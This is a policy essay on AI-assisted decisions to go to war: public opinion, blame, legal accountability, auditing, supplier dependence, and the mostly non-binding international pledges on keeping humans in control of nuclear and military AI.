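Even when people know about a war and dislike it, they may only be able to punish leaders afterwards. In a poll of 20 to 23 November 2026, 57 per cent of Americans said the decision to go to war in Iran was wrong and 25 per cent said it was right. RealClearPolitics' *Reagan Institute Poll* (2026) counts the war among the issues that cost the Republicans both chambers of Congress that month. By then the war had lasted eight months. The defeat might make a future president more cautious about going to war, but that caution would apply whether or not AI had influenced the decision.

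Here, too, wording affected the results. Earlier that month, the Reagan Institute asked about "military actions" against Iran instead of a decision to go to war, and 45 per cent approved while 50 per cent disapproved. In the same survey, 69 per cent said a president should need approval from Congress before launching a sustained campaign against a country that threatens American interests. Such a rule could be a stronger safeguard than general unease about AI, because members of Congress could ask where the president's evidence came from before the campaign began.

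Voters might also support limits that companies set. In the ITIF survey, 53 per cent said AI companies should be allowed to restrict uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, while 29 per cent said companies should have to give the military full access. But 56 per cent had heard little or nothing about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

Leaders also care about blame. In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) ran three experiments with a representative sample of Americans on support for military force, trust in AI-enabled systems and blame for mistakes. Greater autonomy made little difference to how reliable people thought a system was, but they blamed a drone's operator less for a mistake that killed civilians when the drone had more autonomy.

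Nobody has tested whether a head of government would escape blame in the same way. If so, a leader whose war went badly would have a reason to blame the software. But most people want a human to make the final decision, so admitting how much she had relied on AI might anger them instead. If she expected that, she could consult AI less, or consult it just as often and keep quiet about it.

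## Who answers for the decision, and what limits have states accepted?

A state is legally responsible for what its government and armed forces do, whoever or whatever advised them. A leader who blames the software for a failed war may persuade some voters, but has a weak legal defence. AI can still make it harder for a government to explain its decision and for others to work out who made the mistake.

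### What a state has to prove

Article 51 of the UN Charter requires a state that uses force in self-defence to report it to the Security Council immediately. The state then has to convince other governments, and occasionally a court, that it met the conditions for self-defence.

A 2003 ruling by the International Court of Justice shows how demanding this can be. The United States had attacked Iranian oil platforms in 1987 and 1988 and claimed self-defence, partly because a mine had damaged one of its warships. Other mines in the area had serial numbers that matched Iranian ones. The court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", and held that the United States had to prove Iran was responsible.

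Belmar would struggle to meet that standard with a figure of 70 per cent. It is harder to prove what Orsia was about to do than who laid a mine, and the figure doesn't show whether anything short of force would have worked. Belmar could make a stronger case by submitting the underlying evidence, such as the images of fuel trucks beside missile launchers. But if its system had found a faint pattern across 40,000 intercepted messages, and no analyst could describe that pattern, Belmar would have only the figure to submit.

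Evidence that people can check may still be wrong. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, presented the case about Iraq's weapons to the Security Council, and much of it was false. But because he made claims about particular vehicles and tubes, investigators could later establish which claims were false and why analysts had believed them. An unexplained probability would give investigators much less to examine.

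### Secrecy and missing records

Governments already keep most of their reasons for war secret. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites Ashley Deeks's book *The Double Black Box*, about what happens when government secrecy is combined with the opacity of AI. Secrecy keeps the evidence from the public, but a judge or legislator with a security clearance may still see it. If the AI system is also opaque, even that person may be unable to find out why it gave its answer.

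At a congressional hearing on AI and human rights in September 2026, Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, urged policymakers to ask whether anyone can audit a system's decisions afterwards, according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). It can be hard to reconstruct how a complex system reached a recommendation. The hearing was mainly about targeting, but the same difficulty would arise with advice on whether to go to war.

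Good records could make an AI system easier to question than a human adviser. Suppose Belmar kept the exact version of the model, the question, the documents and the settings. An investigator could run the model 100 times with all the evidence and 100 times without the image of the fuel trucks. If the average estimate fell from 70 to 35 per cent, she would know that the original estimate had depended heavily on that image. She could not rerun a conversation with a general. But this works only if someone saved everything, including the model itself, which the company may since have replaced. A leader's private session with a chatbot might leave investigators with only the memories of the people present.

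In the recommendations Erskine compiled, Deeks wants armed forces to commit to open reviews of AI errors, and suggests reviews of civilian casualties as a model. But a review process can exist on paper without holding anyone to account. Military Times reports that the Pentagon's inspector general found in May 2026 that the department's programme for reducing civilian harm had lost staff and funding for a data system, and that a senior steering committee had stopped meeting.

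### Passing the blame

Erskine describes two ways AI advice could make a war seem more permissible than it is. One is "misplaced responsibility", the comforting illusion that a system can take over part of the leader's moral burden. The other is "predicted permissibility", where a system reduces a complicated judgement about whether war is justified to a single confident answer. For example, Belmar's lawyers might disagree about whether a 70 per cent chance of invasion makes an attack imminent. If a system trained on past cases gave a probability of 0.82 that force is lawful, the leader might never hear about the disagreement.

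Erskine recommends teaching leaders that AI outputs are guesses based on data, designing systems that remind users of the systems' limits, and stating that responsibility stays with political and military leaders. These measures require few resources, but they may not achieve much by themselves. Participants in the drone simulation knew that the robot could be wrong, and most still deferred to it when it disagreed with them.

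When an AI system fails, people tend to blame either its design or its user. In *Integrators at War*, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) argue that this overlooks a third group, the "integrators" who fit a system into an existing organisation. In Belmar, they would help decide which intelligence the system received and how its output appeared on screen. They would also have to warn the developers if ministers read "70 per cent" as near certainty.

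Müller and colleagues illustrate the problem with Japanese codes in the Second World War. In 1942 the Japanese repeatedly used the same codeword for Midway, which helped American codebreakers discover the planned attack there. A year later the Japanese transmitted the full escort itinerary for Admiral Yamamoto's flight, and the Americans decrypted it and shot him down. People can give away a code's secrets through how they use it, even when the mathematics behind it is sound. With better integration, in their view, users would have learned to vary their codewords and transmit less.

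Something similar happened with the false report about the Chinese ship. The analyst unintentionally acted as an integrator by putting a chatbot's output into a format that officers trusted.

Müller and colleagues also contrast advice about war with codes. A code has failed if the enemy reads the message, but a recommendation to attack is almost impossible to prove wrong, because nobody can know what would have happened without the war. Some of the factual claims behind a recommendation can still be checked. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for example, inspectors established that the country had no stockpiles of banned weapons. Similarly, if Belmar later captured orders sending Orsia's troops home, it would have strong evidence that the warning of an invasion was wrong. A government can therefore hold people to account for factual claims if it records those claims separately from the advice.

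A machine cannot be morally or legally responsible for anything, so Sienknecht suggests filling the gap with "proxy responsibility". In the recommendations that Erskine compiled, she proposes a new state department of AI, where experts in law, ethics and technology would advise those deciding whether to use force. Ministers could blame this department as they might have blamed the software, but requiring them to record whether they had followed its advice, and why, would make that harder.

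### Depending on suppliers

A government may be unable to account for a model it didn't build. Sarah Logan, who studies intelligence and technology at the Australian National University, argues in Erskine's collection that private companies control most of the data needed for large language models and have little commercial reason to share it. She warns that intelligence agencies therefore cannot easily check the data behind the models they buy, or find out whether an outsider has tampered with it. Much of the data is also English text from the internet, which may be a poor guide to how officials in Orsia think.

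Logan wants all the agencies that use such tools to follow common rules for buying them. Deeks would go further, with contracts that let armed forces examine a system's data, training and limitations. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a government can put heavy pressure on a supplier over how its model is used. But the government may still be unable to find out why the model gave a particular answer, and the company itself may not know.

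Miah Hammond-Errey, a specialist in technology and security, argues that the concentration of power over what she calls the "architecture of AI" (data, connectivity, computing capacity and skilled workers) could change the political calculation about going to war. She argues that AI in social media and the news could also change it. Elon Musk's businesses, for example, include both Grok and the social network X, so one owner could influence both the answers a president receives and the arguments voters see about the same war.

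The division between supplier and state is also becoming less clear. Erskine and Miller note that the US Army commissioned four Silicon Valley executives as lieutenant colonels in June 2025. Hammond-Errey recommends that Australia map its dependence on technology companies and build public alternatives where it needs them. That could give a government more control over its systems, but most states cannot afford to build a leading model. A state-owned model could also be just as opaque as a commercial one, and more likely to repeat what the government already believes.

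### Checks inside government

Osonde Osoba, an AI researcher, argues that even a minimal governance programme could encourage a culture of accountability. He doubts that technical explanations of how a model works would be enough. A minister could receive a perfect explanation of a model's calculations and still not know who was supposed to check its sources.

Osoba also sees a drawback to slow procedures. In a scenario he describes for Erskine's project, they weaken deterrence by lengthening the time a state needs to respond. Suppose Belmar's reviews take six hours and Orsia could seize the island in four. Orsia might attack because it expects to finish before Belmar decides. The need to respond quickly conflicts with Renic's wish for more slack in the process. A government could ease this tension by doing most of the work in peacetime, including testing systems, training staff and deciding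 what questions the systems may answer. It would still need time during the crisis to check the evidence.

Yee-Kuang Heng, a professor of public policy in Tokyo, wants people whose job is to challenge AI-generated analysis, starting long before a crisis. Jenny Davis, a sociologist, calls for "experts in the loop". She thinks people with mainly technical skills are inadequate for decisions about war, and that senior officers and intelligence specialists should hold the central roles, with enough training to understand the tools. Belmar's leader would need an expert in Orsian politics more than an expert in software.

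These ideas are sensible but largely untested. Belmar could test a challenge team by planting 20 false assessments in its exercises over a year and counting how many the team caught. It would also have to count the sound assessments the team rejected, because a team that objected to everything would catch all 20.

AI could also make institutions less likely to learn from criticism. After misjudging Iraq's weapons programs, American intelligence agencies adopted standards that require analysts to describe the quality of their sources and explain their uncertainty. If the next failure is blamed on the software, an agency may replace the software without changing the habits that led people to believe its output.

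### What governments have promised

External limits could matter more if internal checks fail. The main limits since 2022 cover different things, and none creates an enforceable international ban.

| Date | Limit | What it covers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | British, French and American working paper | Human involvement in informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use | Political pledge |
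| September 2024 | Seoul Blueprint for Action | Principles for military AI, with a reference to nuclear weapons | Not binding |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi statement | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Political pledge |
| December 2024 | Section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025 | Nuclear safeguards, including human action to carry out a president's order | Statement of policy in American law |
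| December 2024 | UN resolution 79/239 | Military AI in general; invited states and others to give their views | Recommendation |
| December 2025 | UN resolution 80/23 | AI in nuclear command and control | Recommendation |
| February 2026 | Declaration at a summit in Spain | Responsible military use of AI | Not binding |

The most quoted promise came in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* calls this an encouraging precedent, but points out that the statement did not define how human control should work in practice.

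The earlier working paper was broader. In it, Britain, France and the United States promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, according to *Advancing Governance at the Nexus* (2025) from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Read literally, "informing" could extend the promise to the analyst who checks a missile warning as well as the president who responds to it. Under the Biden and Xi wording, software could do all the analysis as long as a person made the decision. But the broader promise depends on which actions count as critical, and SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025) finds that states have not clearly defined which ones must stay under human oversight.

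Section 1638 makes it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. That principle protects the last stage of the process. Because the section is a statement of policy, it creates no penalty for an official who ignores it.

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues list the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan, which leaves North Korea and Israel. The wording varies by state, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) adds that governments have found it fairly easy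 to disavow a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself but have not formally committed to renouncing one.

Some of these states have also opposed or avoided wider agreements. On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23. The resolution's central concern, according to *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* (Ballawar, 2026), is how to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands. The Indian research organisation ORF reports that 118 states voted for it and nine against, including the United States, Russia, Britain and France. All four have promised human control, so their votes need not mean they want machines to decide. But the votes do suggest that these governments prefer to set the terms of such promises themselves. ORF sees a deeper split between nuclear-armed states and the rest over the role of nuclear weapons.

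At the summit in Spain, 35 states signed the successor to the Seoul blueprint. The United States and China both declined to sign, according to RealClearWire's *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing* (2026), an opinion article. China issued its own statement, reproduced in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, calling for "human-centered" military AI. Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, considers a binding global treaty unlikely in the short term, as Yang reports in *‘Machine warfare is coming’*.

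### What a human in the loop may not know

A government could keep all these promises and still let AI shape everything its leader knows and every option she sees. A human would still be in the loop if she gave the order. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", said Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher who spoke at the September hearing.

In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient. He worries that commanders under pressure may receive lists of options generated by algorithms that neglect more creative solutions. Research by Slovic and his colleagues on lists that omit the option not to launch suggests that such omissions could affect what people choose.

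The European Leadership Network suggests more useful minimum conditions. Decision-makers should know when AI has generated an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and stated confidence, and have the authority and time to disregard it. The false report about the Chinese ship seems to have failed the first condition. Belmar's leader could not meet the second if nobody could tell her what produced the 70 per cent figure. A president with one minute to respond to a missile warning would not have enough time to meet the third, however well she understood the system.

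Conditions like these could be tested. Renic suggests using virtual reality exercises to speed up a decision step by step and find when people can no longer reason about it or intervene. A government could learn, for instance, that ministers usually caught a planted error when they had an hour but rarely when they had ten minutes. It would then know that an approval given in ten minutes offered very little protection against error, although the law would treat it the same as one given in an hour.

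### Wars without nuclear weapons

Almost none of these limits covers advice on starting a non-nuclear war. According to SIPRI (2026), the United States affirms "human control" over nuclear decisions but promotes the looser standard of "human judgement" for the use of conventional force. The Pentagon's 2023 directive requires weapons with autonomous functions to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it does not cover the advice a president reads before a war. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

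Erskine and Miller call the neglect of decisions to go to war a "conspicuous blind spot" in discussions of international regulation. The UN Charter already forbids an unlawful war, whoever recommended it, which is one possible argument against a new rule. But the Charter does not regulate how a government reaches its decision. Belmar would break no rule by attacking on the basis of an untested model, provided the attack turned out to meet the conditions for self-defence.

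Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to review the legality of any new "weapon, means or method of warfare". Müller and colleagues think AI systems that advise on going to war should arguably face the same review, though nobody can fully determine in advance what an AI system will do. A government could object that a program advising ministers is not a means of warfare. The Protocol also deals with how states fight rather than whether they go to war, and the United States never ratified it.

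Erskine wants states to add "supplementary responsibilities of restraint" to the existing rules on going to war, covering how leaders should and should not use AI in these decisions. Benjamin Zala, a specialist in nuclear politics who also contributed to Erskine's collection, would limit how governments use AI warnings, giving priority to tasks such as working out how to evade an attack. Belmar could adopt a similar rule that let it move its fleet out of harbour in response to an AI warning but not use the warning as grounds for an attack. Orsia could still mistake the departing ships for an attack, so Belmar might want to tell Orsia what the ships were doing.

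### Promises that nobody can check

Limits on the AI that helps write a president's briefings would be harder to verify than limits on missile silos, which satellites can photograph. Inspectors could examine one version of a system while the government ran another, and the same general-purpose model could be used to write letters and to assess a rival's intentions. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) identifies the difficulty of detecting cheating and states' reluctance to disclose their capabilities as obstacles to AI arms control. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), by Xiao, Sun and colleagues at Tsinghua University in Beijing, also cites problems of verification and a lack of trust, and calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic. It proposes that China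 and the United States break nuclear decisions into separate steps and look for red lines that both could accept.

An American and a Chinese expert proposed more specific limits in September 2026, shortly before Xi visited Washington. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026) presents their proposals, and The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* gives the details. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyber attack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed that AI should never independently decide to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also wanted a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries could not use the same words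 to justify different amounts of autonomy.

These proposals come closer than most to addressing the decision to start a conflict, because a cyber attack on nuclear command could start a war without anyone firing a shot. But they concern what a machine may do by itself, and as reported, neither proposal would limit a model that advised a president to order the same attack. Neither government has publicly endorsed them.

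Jiang also proposed a military hotline for AI incidents, so that one side could explain that an operation was accidental or unauthorised. A call would come too late to stop two automated systems that escalate in 18 seconds, but it might stop the governments from escalating further. The hotline would help only if somebody answered, and in February 2023 Chinese officials refused calls from their American counterparts about a Chinese balloon over the United States. Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, says that no one in the Chinese system wants to talk until the leadership has agreed a response, which may take days.

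After Trump and Xi met in September, their governments published different accounts of what they had agreed. The Chinese version said that "AI must be kept under human control", without limiting this to nuclear weapons. The American version included a dialogue on "Super Intelligence", with another exchange due by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks notes that neither the dialogue nor the channel has any means of verification or enforcement, and compares them to the voluntary measures that the United States and the Soviet Union used to avoid accidents. Those included a 1963 hotline and a 1972 agreement on incidents at sea. Such measures are easy to abandon, as Russia showed in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement.

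Kimball wants the nuclear-armed states to go further, with regular reports from military officials on their use of AI in nuclear operations, independent audits, and automated "firebreaks" that block actions leading to nuclear escalation. National auditors could do some of this without revealing secrets to a rival, but the rival would then have to trust those auditors.

Perry World House thinks people often overstate the obstacles to agreement. Armed forces adopt new technology slowly, so an agreement would not become obsolete as soon as a company released a better model. Many standards for testing commercial AI are already public, so rivals can refer to them without revealing secret programmes. This is a good argument for agreeing on how to test a warning system, but it applies less to a leader's private use of a chatbot, which needs no military programme and may leave nothing to inspect.

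Even a promise that nobody can verify may have some effect at home. An officer could cite it when refusing to connect a model to a launch system, and a legislator could ask whether the government was keeping it. States also have their own reasons to keep control of nuclear weapons, so many would probably honour the promise anyway. The promise is least dependable from states that fear losing their weapons in a first strike, and Horowitz expects those states to take the most risks with AI.
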